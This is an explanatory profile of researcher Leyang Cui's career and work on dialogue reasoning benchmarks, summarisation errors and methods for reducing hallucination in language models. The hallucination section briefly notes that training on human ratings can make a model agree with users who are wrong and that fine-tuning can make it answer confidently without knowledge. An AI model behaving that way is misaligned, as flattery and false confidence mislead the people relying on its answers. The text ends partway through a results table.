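# Leyang Cui: career and research on dialogue reasoning and hallucination in language models

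## Who is Leyang Cui, and where has Cui worked?

Leyang Cui is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with programs for reading and writing human language. Cui did doctoral research in a joint programme of Zhejiang University and Westlake University, both in Hangzhou, China, and then joined Tencent AI Lab, a research laboratory of the Chinese internet company Tencent. Cui's doctoral papers are mostly about grammar, and reasoning in text and conversation. From 2023, the papers focus more on large language models: why they produce falsehoods, how to make them produce fewer, and how far a good score on a standard test can mislead. Almost all of this work is joint, and most of the later papers list a co-author first.

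A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It can write whole pages this way, but no step checks whether the text is true. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

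Developers usually train such a model in two rounds. The first is very large, and the second, called fine-tuning, uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Researchers compare the results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. How informative a benchmark is depends on its tasks, and a good part of Cui's work is building harder ones.

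*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey with Cui as third of 15 authors, applies the field's term "hallucination" to output that departs from the user's input, contradicts the model's own earlier text or conflicts with established facts. For example, a summary of a letter might include a person who is not in the letter, a story might give the heroine a brother after introducing her as an only child, or an answer might give the wrong birth date for a real politician.

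### Doctoral research and two internships

Cui's publication record begins in 2019. Cui's earliest conference paper in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, was written with Yue Zhang and is about sequence labelling, the task of giving each word in a sentence a tag such as its part of speech. An undated biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, describes Cui as a final-year doctoral candidate at Zhejiang and Westlake, advised by Yue Zhang, with interests in sequence labelling, syntactic parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and chatbots. The same page has talks on papers from 2023, when Cui was already at Tencent, so the biography is probably some years older than the rest of the page. It does not help to date the degree.

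Cui seems to have worked mainly at Westlake. *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a test of whether a program can pick the logically correct next line of a conversation, lists both universities beside Cui's name, but its contact address is at Westlake, where Cui's adviser, Yue Zhang, also worked. Zhang played a large part in Cui's research in these years, co-authoring all 17 of Cui's conference papers from 2019 to 2022 in the bibliography. Cui is first author of six of them.

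Some of Cui's other co-authors worked at companies. Cui contributed to *MuTual* during an internship at Microsoft Research Asia, where all the paper's other co-authors except the adviser worked. They were Yu Wu, Shujie Liu and Ming Zhou. Wu co-wrote three more conference papers with Cui in 2021, and Liu co-wrote one of them.

Cui's other internship was also at Tencent, but outside the AI Lab. *Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2022) studied why chatbots lose coherence when they have to build on their own earlier replies. According to a footnote, the work was done during an internship at the Pattern Recognition Center of WeChat AI, the research group attached to Tencent's messaging app. The paper appeared in March 2022 and lists Westlake as Cui's affiliation, with a Tencent address for correspondence.

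### Tencent AI Lab and the writing assistant

*Effidit* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a technical report on a writing assistant, lists Cui ninth among 13 authors under Tencent AI Lab. The list doesn't separate staff from interns, so it shows that Cui had joined the lab by August 2022 but not when a permanent job began. Cui's position is clearer by May 2023. *Enhancing Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Explanations* (Fei, Cui and colleagues, 2023) lists Cui at the lab as a corresponding author, who shares responsibility for the paper after publication. The first author, Yuejiao Fei, was an intern there. Cui had been an intern in another part of Tencent about fourteen months earlier.

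Effidit, short for "efficient and intelligent editing", works in Chinese and English. Tencent released the first version in April 2022. The tool completes phrases and sentences, corrects errors, rewords or lengthens text, builds sentences from keywords and suggests words as the user types. Phrase completion uses the text on both sides of the cursor. For example, if a user has typed "B" before "Spears", the top suggestions fit both the initial and the surname. Effidit also suggests whole sentences, some retrieved from a collection of good web text and others written by a language model.

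The sentences from the language model needed special care, because a system that always takes the most probable next token tends to go round in circles. Shi and colleagues show GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continuing a passage about a video game by repeating, almost word for word, that a critic found the controls too simple. Their remedy was contrastive search, a method from a separate paper. At each step the system keeps only the most probable candidates, typically between three and ten, and gives each candidate *v* a score:

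score(*v*) = (1 − α) × *p*(*v*) − α × *s*(*v*)

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model gives the candidate. The penalty *s*(*v*) is the candidate's greatest similarity to any token already in the text, measured by comparing the model's internal representations of the two. The weight of the penalty is α, which ranges from 0 to 1. The candidate with the highest score becomes the next token. When α = 0, this is the most probable candidate; as α rises, a candidate that resembles earlier text needs a higher probability to be chosen. Contrastive decoding, despite its similar name, is a different technique that compares the probabilities two models give to each token.

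Shi and colleagues do not say who built which part of Effidit, so crediting Cui with any one function would be wrong. Cui's role is clearer in two 2023 papers on grammatical error correction, the task Effidit's error checker performs.

Fei and colleagues objected that grammar correction tools change a learner's sentence without giving the reason. In "I enjoy study accounting", a corrector will replace "study" with "studying", and a beginner may wrongly conclude that the cause is the "-ing" in "accounting" rather than the verb "enjoy". Their dataset, EXPECT, has 21,017 examples in which annotators marked the words that justify a correction and assigned the mistake to one of 15 error types. Their best model trained on it scored 70.77 on a measure that rewards precision more than completeness, while three researchers who did the task by hand averaged 77.19. In a separate human evaluation, the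 explanations helped second-language learners decide whether to accept a correction.

The other paper introduced RobustGEC, a benchmark of 5,000 test cases that measures whether a program still corrects a mistake when unrelated words nearby are changed. Cui was the second of the paper's five authors. *CoCoGEC* (2026) uses RobustGEC to test a training method that varies the irrelevant parts of a sentence while leaving the error in place. After RobustGEC, Cui and other co-authors tested language models in much the same way, by altering the questions in an existing benchmark of school mathematics.

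### Colleagues, and two people named Yue Zhang

Shuming Shi and Wei Bi, who were first and sixth author on the Effidit report, became Cui's most frequent co-authors at Tencent. Of the 42 conference papers that dblp lists for Cui, Shi is on 12 and Bi is on 11, including eight they share. Neither appears on any of these papers before 2023, which fits Cui's arrival at the lab in 2022. The hallucination survey also lists both at Tencent AI Lab.

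Cui's position on the author lists changed at the same time. Of the 25 conference papers from 2023 to 2025, Cui is first author of none, second author of ten and third author of another ten. In this field the first author is usually the person who did most of the hands-on work, often a student, so the change suggests that Cui moved towards guiding other people's projects. The EXPECT paper, with an intern as first author and Cui as second, is one documented case.

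Two of Cui's co-authors are named Yue Zhang. One is the doctoral adviser at Westlake, who is usually listed last or near the end of a paper's authors. The other worked at Soochow University and is the first author of the hallucination survey. RobustGEC and a 2025 conference paper on reducing hallucination also list a Yue Zhang first, followed by Cui and other Tencent colleagues, and this is almost certainly the Soochow researcher. Confusing the two would make Cui's main work on hallucination look like a continuation of the doctoral partnership, when it came out of a new group at Tencent.

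### Where Cui works now

The evidence about Cui's position since mid-2025 conflicts. On 31 July 2025 Cui had a 45-minute keynote slot at FEVER, a workshop on automated fact-checking held in Vienna (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of the Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)*). The programme, in *The Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop* (2025), lists "Leyang Cui, Tencent" among five invited speakers but gives no title for the talk.

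However, *SeqPE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the previous month on how to represent token order inside a model, describes Cui as an independent researcher in China. It describes Wei Bi and Deng Cai, another colleague from the AI Lab, in the same words. This is better evidence than the workshop list, because organisers often take a speaker's affiliation from an invitation or an old web page, whereas co-authors normally agree on the wording of an author note. Li and colleagues also had no general reason to leave Tencent out, since they list a different co-author, Peilin Zhao, at the company. Cui may still have had a job at Tencent and done this work privately.

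Two later papers suggest that Cui was working with groups outside Tencent by 2025, but neither identifies an employer. In *First, Do No Harm* (2025), Xu, Lyu and colleagues built an AI supervisor that points out ethical mistakes to trainee counsellors. Cui's name has no affiliation mark there, and the institutions on the first page are three universities and a hospital. The most recent preprint in the bibliography, *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), lists Cui as sixth of ten authors and came out of an internship at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

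Cui's most recent published affiliation is probably the least reliable. The journal page for the hallucination survey, dated January 2026, lists Cui at Westlake University. A return to the university is unlikely, because the same page lists Bi and Cai at Tencent AI Lab, although the *SeqPE* note had described both as independent seven months earlier. The affiliations therefore seem to date from an earlier stage of the survey, which first appeared as a preprint in September 2023. Cui was already at Tencent by then, so the Westlake entry may come from an old account in the journal's submission system.

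In March 2026 Tencent dissolved the AI Lab and moved some of its staff to the team behind Hunyuan, the company's family of language models. Reports of the closure do not mention where Cui went. If the *SeqPE* note reflects a real departure, Cui had left at least nine months earlier and the reorganisation did not affect him or her. Cui's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, lists no employer, and Cui's current post is unknown.

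## What did the doctoral research find about reasoning in dialogue and text?

Much of Cui's doctoral research examines how a program can write fluently and score well on tests without following what a text implies. In 2020 Cui and co-authors published two benchmarks that expose this weakness, one for conversation and one for formal logic. The reported scores come from models of that time, and models have improved greatly since.

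### MuTual

Chatbots at the time were either retrieval systems, which picked a reply from a stock of existing sentences, or generative systems, which wrote a new one. Some came close to human scores on the usual tests, but in practice they often gave replies that made no sense in the situation. Cui and colleagues suspected that the tests were too easy, because a program could solve most items by matching the language of the reply to that of the conversation.

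MuTual has 8,860 items, each with a short conversation and four possible next lines. All four fit the topic, but only one follows logically. The material came from English listening exams for Chinese high-school students, who hear a conversation and answer a question with three options. Because a chatbot has to continue a conversation, annotators rewrote the exams. They cut each conversation off after the clue to the answer, turned the correct option into a correct reply and the two wrong options into wrong replies, and wrote a third wrong reply based on the correct option. In one item, a customer praises her dinner at a restaurant, and a wrong reply has the waiter apologise for her bad evening.

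The annotators also copied phrases from the conversation into wrong replies to mislead programs that match words. In the finished set, 10.63% of the words in wrong replies also occur in the conversation, compared with 9.98% of the words in correct replies.

One item requires a small subtraction. A woman asks what time it is in New York, and a man answers that it is 5 pm where they are and that New York is six hours behind. The correct reply says it is 11 am there. Matching words does not help, because "11 am" never appears in the conversation, while one wrong reply repeats "5 pm" by asking whether it is 5 pm in New York as well. Another wrong reply gives the right time but says the difference is seven hours, so a program that had worked out 11 am would still need to check the rest of the sentence. The third wrong reply puts New York ahead, at 11 pm. A version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model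 trained to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, chose the reply with 5 pm.

Cui and colleagues sorted a sample of items from the test set by the reasoning they require. They found that 31% depend on predicting what a speaker intends to do and 24% on combining several facts. Another 16% depend on the situation, such as where the speakers are or how they know each other, and 13% on a speaker's attitude. Arithmetic accounts for 7%, and other everyday knowledge for the remaining 9%.

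RoBERTa chose the correct reply in 71.3% of the test items, compared with 93.8% for three specialists in language processing. A method that compares only vocabulary scored 27.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, although it had scored 55% on an older test made from technical-support chats. Networks designed to match replies to conversations scored at most 29.9%.

RoBERTa probably reasoned less well than its 71.3% score suggests. When the researchers removed the conversation and left only the four replies, the model still chose correctly 43.7% of the time. The drop shows that the conversation matters, as the researchers concluded, but 43.7% is still about 19 points above chance, so the replies alone must contain clues to the answer. Shuffling the lines of the conversation lowered the score of another version of the model by only 3.8 points.

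MuTual-plus, a harder variant, replaces one of the four replies with an all-purpose line, such as a request to repeat the question. If that line replaces the correct reply, it becomes the right choice because the other three are wrong. This tests whether a chatbot can detect when none of the other replies is suitable. The best model, a version of RoBERTa that compares all four replies at once, reached 64.3%. The same model scored 40.2% when trained only on the original MuTual, which has no all-purpose lines.

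### LogiQA and its successors

Many MuTual items require social knowledge as well as logic. For *LogiQA*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) wanted questions that supply most of the necessary facts and leave only the deduction to be done. They took 8,678 such questions from China's national civil-service examination and had professionals translate them into English. Cui and the first author, Jian Liu, contributed equally.

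Each question has a paragraph and four possible answers, and involves one or more of five kinds of deduction. Categorical reasoning is about whether something belongs to a group, and uses words such as "all" and "none". Sufficient conditional reasoning uses statements of the form "if P, then Q", and necessary conditional reasoning uses "P only if Q". Disjunctive reasoning uses "either ... or", and conjunctive reasoning uses "both ... and".

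In one question, Hank tells Jimmy that he will go climbing the next day if it doesn't rain. It drizzles, Hank goes climbing anyway, and Jimmy accuses him of breaking his word. The correct answer is that Jimmy's reasoning is illogical. Hank said only what he would do if it didn't rain, and "if P, then Q" does not imply "if not P, then not Q".

The models answered a much lower percentage of these questions correctly than of MuTual's. BERT is the Google model that RoBERTa improved on.

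| | MuTual | MuTual-plus | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Matching words | 27.9 | 27.8 | 28.4 |
| BERT | 64.8 | 51.4 | 32.1 |
| RoBERTa | 71.3 | 62.6 | 35.3 |
| People | 93.8 | 93.0 | 86.0 |

The human score for LogiQA is the average of three postgraduate students' scores on 500 questions. For 95% of the questions, at least one of the three was right. RoBERTa answered 55% of the categorical questions correctly but only 17% to 23% of each of the other kinds, which is worse than guessing. It also chose wrong answers that superficially resembled the text. For example, one paragraph defines children's products as those intended for play or use by children of 12 or under. RoBERTa chose the bumper cars that "children love to play" instead of the correct answer, comic books for ten-year-olds.

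Without the paragraph, RoBERTa's accuracy on LogiQA fell to 28.9%, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the questions contain few accidental clues. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because RoBERTa reached only 35% even with the paragraph, and a stronger model might exploit clues that it could not.

In 2023, Liu, Liu and colleagues released a second version of LogiQA, *Logiqa2.0 dataset*, with Cui as third of seven authors. The new version adds a task in which a program decides whether one statement follows from another. According to the accompanying journal article, *LogiQA 2.0* (2023), the revision also enlarged the dataset, improved the translation and removed unsuitable items.

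By 2023, results depended heavily on the model. *Towards LogiGLUE* (2023) reports that Flan-T5-large, a fairly small model, reached 37.9% after fine-tuning on LogiQA, hardly better than RoBERTa three years earlier. But *LogiCoT* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 already did well on the questions without worked examples.

LogiCoT, on which Cui is third of six authors, was an attempt to pass some of this ability on to a smaller model. The researchers gave GPT-4 logic problems and their correct answers and had it write out the reasoning step by step. They used 68,983 of these examples to fine-tune LLaMA-7b, an open model from Meta, which then beat comparable open models on tests of logic. Three annotators rated 200 of GPT-4's explanations, which averaged 4.7 out of 5 for coherence and 4.5 for faithfulness. These ratings matter more than whether the explanations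 reached the correct answers, because GPT-4 was given the answers and its explanations could still contain unsound steps.

A high score on LogiQA does not prove that a model reasons reliably, either. A University of Auckland thesis, *Developing And Assessing Language Models For Logical Reasoning Over Natural Language*, shows that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse when the researchers shuffled the answer options or changed the correct option.

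LogiQA is still in use. The survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a common test for language models and counts 15,937 entries in Chinese and English. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses the 2020 version to compare methods of estimating how far to trust the answers of models that write out long chains of reasoning. The old 51-point gap between RoBERTa and people does not measure how such models perform.

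### Did BERT use commonsense knowledge?

A model may answer correctly by relying on an accidental pattern in the test. In *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) therefore examined BERT's internal workings as it answered CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question. Its makers built the test from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts that links, for example, "bird" to "countryside", where birds live. Cui and colleagues therefore knew which word in each question the right answer should connect to.

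BERT processes text in 12 layers, each with 12 components called attention heads. To update a token's representation, each head gives every token in the text a weight that determines how much that token contributes. If BERT uses the fact that birds live in the countryside, some heads should give a large weight to the link from "countryside" to "bird".

Some of BERT's attention heads linked the answer to the expected word in the question even before fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA. In the best head, the answer's strongest link to the question went to that word in 46.8% of cases, compared with 10.5% for random weights. BERT must have picked up this knowledge from its general training. But the average over all 144 heads was only 12.4%, so most heads carried little of it. Fine-tuning raised the average to 17.4% and the best head to 49.2%.

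The researchers then compared the five options for each question. When none of the 12 heads in the top layer gave the correct option the strongest link, BERT answered correctly 20.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When all 12 did, BERT was right every time, though this happened for only 36 questions.

This correlation could arise even if BERT didn't use the links, so Cui and colleagues also switched off attention heads. Accuracy fell faster when they started with the heads whose links best matched the answers, which is better evidence that BERT relied on those links. They also tested a simple shortcut, choosing the option that occurred most often with the question's key word in a million Wikipedia documents. It gave the correct answer in only 18.2% of cases, slightly below chance.

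Commonsense links explain only part of BERT's performance. The researchers also tried reading the answer from lower layers. Layer 10 was almost as accurate as layer 11, at 53.4% against 56.5%, although its links agreed with the model's choices much less often. Other information in layer 10 must therefore have helped the model answer. Even with all its layers, BERT answered only 58.6% of the questions correctly.

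### Unfamiliar names and sentence structure

A model's training data cannot cover what becomes known later. Facebook's chatbot Blender, trained on Reddit posts from before the pandemic, replied "That's great news" when a user wrote of testing positive for COVID-19. The usual remedy was to look up the unfamiliar term in a knowledge base and add the result to the input. But Cui, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Knowledge Enhanced Fine-Tuning for Better Handling Unseen Entities in Dialogue Generation* that Wikipedia had no entry for 47.9% of the trending topic words they took from Reddit. Another 24.8% had several meanings, so a lookup could return the wrong one.

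People often guess an unknown word from its context. Someone who reads "I want to submit a paper to EMNLP" can tell that EMNLP is probably a conference or a journal. The researchers trained Blender to do the same with two additional tasks. In the first, they hid the name and trained the model to produce its Wikipedia definition from the rest of the sentence. In the second, the model had to rewrite the sentence with a broader category in place of the name, so that "EMNLP" became "conference". The quantity that training minimises, the loss, was the sum of the errors on the three tasks:

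loss = loss(reply) + loss(definition) + loss(category)

The system needs the knowledge base only during training. In conversation, it relies on the context alone.

Cui and colleagues tested the model on topics absent from its training conversations, without any lookup. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected the model finds a human's actual reply, fell from 19.9 to 18.4. The F1 score rose from 12.9 to 16.7. F1 combines precision *P*, here the share of the model's words that also occur in the human reply, with recall *R*, the share of the human's words that the model produced:

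F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is a crude measure of a conversation, because repeating the user's last line scored 13.7, more than the ordinary fine-tuned Blender. The human ratings are more convincing. On a scale from 0 to 2, knowledge rose from 1.37 to 1.62 and coherence from 1.51 to 1.70. However, the method teaches a model to make plausible guesses and does not check whether they are true. For example, given a sentence that praises a hidden colour and then adds that blue is nice too, the model supplied a definition of purple.

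Cui's work on grammar used a similar approach. In the 2019 paper on sequence labelling, the system considered the likely labels of other words when labelling each one. *Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing* (Cui, Yang and Zhang, 2021) dealt with parsing that divides a sentence into nested phrases. The researchers added two training tasks to an existing parser, one to predict which phrases occur side by side and one to learn which kinds of phrase can appear inside such groups. The paper, presented at a conference in 2022, reports an F1 of 95.92 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences with hand-made analyses. F1 combines precision, the share of the parser's phrases that are correct (96.14%), and recall, the share of the correct phrases that it finds (95.70%). The original parser had an F1 of 95.72, so the gain was tiny. On six other kinds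 of text, including dialogue, law and fiction, the average rose more, from 86.88 to 89.85.

### Counting errors in summaries

Automatic summaries raise a related problem, since a fluent sentence may misstate the article it came from. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2020) used 150 news articles to compare four extractive systems, which copy whole sentences from the article, and six abstractive systems, which write their own. Cui was one of three authors who contributed equally.

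Annotators marked eight types of error. Five concern accuracy: unnecessary material, missing key points, distorted facts from the article, false additions from outside it, and positive statements turned negative or the reverse. The other three are repetition, wrong word forms and wrong word order. Each error lowers a system's score, with minor, major and critical errors weighted in the ratio 1:5:10.

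The extractive systems never distorted or invented a fact, since they only copy text. Their main fault was including unnecessary material. The oldest abstractive system distorted facts 304 times and added 42 false ones. Letting a similar system copy words from the article reduced these numbers to 14 and zero.

Extractive systems generally scored higher, but the best system was abstractive. BART, a model with extensive general training in reading and writing text, scored 89.37 out of 100 and distorted only two facts. The best extractive system scored 86.03. A system could therefore be faithful without copying whole sentences. A method that just takes the first three sentences of the article came fourth.

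The study also showed that ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, reveals little about accuracy. ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. One system that combined extraction with rewriting ranked fifth of the ten by ROUGE but ninth when people counted errors.

Even the human-written summaries, which scored 96.41, contained 63 accuracy errors. One said an event took place on Wednesday, though the article gave only the date, 1 April. Such a detail may be true, but a reader cannot confirm it from the article, and a system trained on such summaries may learn to add unsupported details.

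## How does the Tencent research explain and reduce hallucination?

The annotators in the summary study could check each sentence against a news article. A chatbot often answers without a source text, which makes its errors harder to find. Cui's main work at Tencent addresses these errors with a survey of the field and two methods for reducing hallucination. One method changes how a model picks each token, and the other changes the examples developers use to fine-tune it.

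### Types and causes of hallucination

The survey, *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in December 2025, more than two years after the preprint. Cui was the corresponding author. Four co-authors, including first author Yue Zhang of Soochow University, worked on it as interns at Tencent AI Lab.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate each type of hallucination with a short exchange. In the input-conflicting example, a model summarises a text about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, but calls him Lucas. In the context-conflicting example, a model answering a question about the head of the NBA, the American basketball league, first names Adam Silver and later calls him Stern, his predecessor's name. In the fact-conflicting example, a model says the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was Queen Urraca of Castile, when she was Dulce of Barcelona. Most of the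 survey is about fact-conflicting hallucination, because it causes more trouble in practice and there is often no single authority to check an answer against.

Zhang and colleagues broadened the definition of this last type before publication. In Cui's January 2024 summary of their work for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the definition covers only content unfaithful to established knowledge. The journal version adds content that established knowledge cannot verify. The broader definition gives annotators a clear rule, but it also includes harmless output, such as an idea for a research paper. Zhang and colleagues concede that hallucinations are "not always harmful".

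Other researchers define hallucination differently. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, says the term is still hard to define precisely, partly because people interpret the same output differently. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, uses a narrower definition, under which a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has a factuality problem but is not hallucinating. Zhang and colleagues count this as hallucination too. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, since cleaner data may stop a model from repeating a popular myth but won't stop it from inventing a book title.

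The survey traces the causes of hallucination from a model's training to its use. A model may never have learned a fact, or may have learned a false one from the web. It can also mistake words that often occur together for a fact. Models tend to overestimate their knowledge, and fine-tuning can make this worse. If the example answers contain facts that the model never learned, it learns to answer confidently even when it lacks the knowledge. Training on human ratings can also teach a model to agree with users who are wrong.

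Generation itself adds errors. An early mistake becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so later text may support it. Many systems also choose at random among the more probable tokens to vary the text, which sometimes leads to a false statement.

Missing knowledge cannot fully explain hallucination, because a model can get a fact wrong even when it has learned it. In July 2023, ChatGPT correctly gave Denver's population in the 2020 census when asked in English, but gave wrong figures when it answered in Chinese.

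### Remedies at each stage

Developers can intervene at any of these stages. They can filter the training text or give more weight to reliable sources, as Meta did with Wikipedia for its Llama 2 models. For fine-tuning, they can check a small set of examples by hand or add some in which the right reply is "I don't know".

They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers earn rewards and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Zhang and colleagues describe a scheme by the researcher John Schulman. A correct answer earns 1 if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs 2 if hesitant and 4 if confident. If *p* is the probability that the model is right, the average reward for a confident answer is:

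*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8, so the scheme rewards answering when the model is more than 80% likely to be right. A hesitant answer earns half as much on average, 2.5*p* − 2. Hesitation is never the best choice, because a confident answer earns more above 80% and "I don't know" earns more below it.

Most of the research in the survey concerns the last stage, when the model is already in use. A system can look facts up, compare several answers to the same question, have several models debate, or change the rule for choosing tokens. These methods usually require fewer resources than retraining.

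The basic account did not change between 2023 and publication, since Cui's 2024 summary lists the same three types of hallucination and much the same causes. The journal version adds later benchmarks and studies, including the two methods Cui helped develop.

### Induce-then-Contrast Decoding

In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained a model to state falsehoods and used it to steer the original model away from them. Their method, Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD), is a form of contrastive decoding. Earlier versions of contrastive decoding usually compared a large model with a small one.

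The researchers first had ChatGPT rewrite true sentences as fluent false ones, for example by changing the location of a planned conference from Bangkok to Singapore. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on false text like this. For question answering, they used 10,000 false answers from an existing dataset, and for biographies, they had ChatGPT write 3,500 false ones.

When the original model writes a reply, both models assign a probability to every possible next token *t*. ICD combines them:

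score(*t*) = β × log *p*<sub>original</sub>(*t*) − log *p*<sub>copy</sub>(*t*)

A token scores high if the original gives it a high probability and the copy gives it a low one. The positive number β sets how much weight the original gets. The softmax function then turns the scores into new probabilities.

Subtracting the copy's predictions for every token would make the output worse, because the copy still gets grammar and common sense right. ICD therefore considers only tokens to which the original model gives a reasonably high probability. The researchers describe the cutoff as a fraction α of the top token's probability, but their formula compares logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates probabilities.

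The following numbers are invented, with β = 1 and α = 0.1:

| Token | Original | Copy | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.56 | 0.14 |
| True | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| Irrelevant | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.30 | excluded |

The original model alone would choose the false token. With ICD, the true token scores much higher than the false one, because fine-tuning on falsehoods made the copy much less likely to produce the true token. The irrelevant token would have scored highest, but its probability is below the cut-off of 0.04. The example also shows that ICD can only promote a true token that is already fairly likely under the original model, because the method adds no knowledge.

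The researchers used two main tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. MC1 is the percentage of questions for which the model gives the best answer its highest score. MC2 measures how much probability the model gives to correct answers rather than false ones, and MC3 measures how often correct answers score above every false one. For FActScore, the model writes biographies, a program splits them into single facts, and the score is the percentage of those facts that a reference source supports.

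The results below are for chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion or 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The DoLa method compares predictions from different layers of one model.

| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B alone | 37.62 | 54.60 | 28.12 | 63.8 |
| 70B alone | 37.70 | 58.99 | 29.79 | 64.4 |
| 7B with DoLa | 32.97 | 60.84 | 29.50 | 61.3 |
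| 70B contrasted with 7B | 33.66 | 59.97 | 33.07 | 60.3 |
| 7B with ICD | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 | 66.3 |

Most of the gain on TruthfulQA depends on the fine-tuned copy. When the researchers used the original model with a misleading prompt as the contrast, MC1 barely changed, at 37.87. With the version of Llama 2 from before its chat training as the contrast, MC1 was 41.79. ICD did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 46.02 with the method and 46.35 without it.

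ICD raised the 7B model's FActScore by only 2.5 points. This comparison is fairer than the one with the 70B model because the 7B model wrote a similar share of the requested biographies with ICD (36.1%) and without it (37.5%). The 70B model wrote 50.5%, and comparing it with the 7B model overstates the benefit of ICD. If the 7B model declined to write mainly about obscure people, it had an easier set of facts to get right.

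Zhang and colleagues also reported that, with ICD, Llama 2 7B matched ChatGPT on TruthfulQA, and Mistral 7B, another small open model, matched GPT-4. They compared the small models with the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Because they used only one multiple-choice test, the results do not show that the small models contained as much factual knowledge as the large ones.

According to *HalluLens*, MC1 may have scored more than 200 TruthfulQA items, about a quarter of the total, as wrong although they were factually correct. ICD's gain of 8.7 points equals about 71 questions. These flaws in the test affect the model with and without ICD, so they don't cancel the improvement, but they make it hard to tell how much of it reflects greater truthfulness.

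ICD also takes roughly twice the computation per token, because the copy is as large as the original. It needs the probability of every token as well, and these probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. The survey acknowledges this second problem for decoding methods in general and calls for work on models that return only text. The problem affects outside users more than a model's developer, who has access to the probabilities.

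Later researchers have kept the contrast and changed how they produce the bad model. *HICD* (2025) induces hallucination by spreading out the model's attention. Its scoring rule, with a positive weight γ, is:

(1 + γ) × log *p*<sub>original</sub>(*t*) − γ × log *p*<sub>induced</sub>(*t*)

Dividing by γ gives ICD's rule with β = 1 + 1/γ, so the two rules rank tokens the same way. *DHI* (2026) trains its hallucinating model on true data with a modified loss, so it needs no false examples.

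Researchers still use the general approach. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, calls them an effective tool against hallucination and describes versions for models that interpret images, where contrastive decoding reduces mentions of objects that are not in the picture. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) cites ICD and several successors, one designed for efficiency. But most of the evidence comes from small models. *LayerCake* (2025), which contrasts layers within one model, reports tests on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, about the size that Zhang and colleagues used two years earlier. Larger models may benefit less if they already rank the true token first.

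### Knowledge Consistent Alignment

ICD corrects a model while it generates text. Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent some hallucinations earlier, during fine-tuning, in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*. Cui is the third of six authors, and the first author, Fanqi Wan, did part of the work as an intern at Tencent AI Lab.

Their example is a request for help with training GPT-2 by direct preference optimization, a technique from 2023. A model trained on older data has information about GPT-2 but none about the technique. Fine-tuning it on an expert's answer may teach it to write confidently about things it has never learned.

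The researchers' method, Knowledge Consistent Alignment (KCA), finds such examples with the help of a stronger model. From 70,000 fine-tuning examples, GPT-3.5 selected those that require factual knowledge. For each one, it wrote a passage containing the necessary facts, along with three multiple-choice questions about them, each with four options. The model to be fine-tuned then answered the questions. The pass mark was 0.67, slightly more than two out of three, so the model had to answer all three correctly, which random guessing would achieve once in 64 attempts on average.

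Wan and colleagues compared three ways of treating the examples a model failed. Open-book tuning adds the passage of facts to the instruction, so the model can answer from that passage. Discard tuning removes the example. Refusal tuning keeps the question but replaces the answer with a statement that the model lacks the necessary facts.

The researchers tested four models on six benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, GPT-4 judged whether each reply contained a false statement. The other two, MS MARCO and ACI-Bench, test answers or medical notes based on a supplied text. The researchers scored these with ROUGE, a word-matching measure that Cui and others had found in 2020 to be a poor indicator of accuracy. In the results for Llama 2 7B below, the first four columns give the percentage of replies with a hallucination, so lower is better. Higher is better in the other columns. Helpfulness is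 GPT-4's average rating, from 1 to 10, on the first four benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning | LIMAEval | VicunaEval | WizardLMEval | TruthfulQA | MS MARCO | ACI-Bench | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.03 | 24.36 | 49.50 | 63.83 | 27.12 | 42.79 | 7.8 |
| Open-book | 31.69 | 21.15 | 45.54 | 59.04 | 24.58 | 43.22 | 7.8 |
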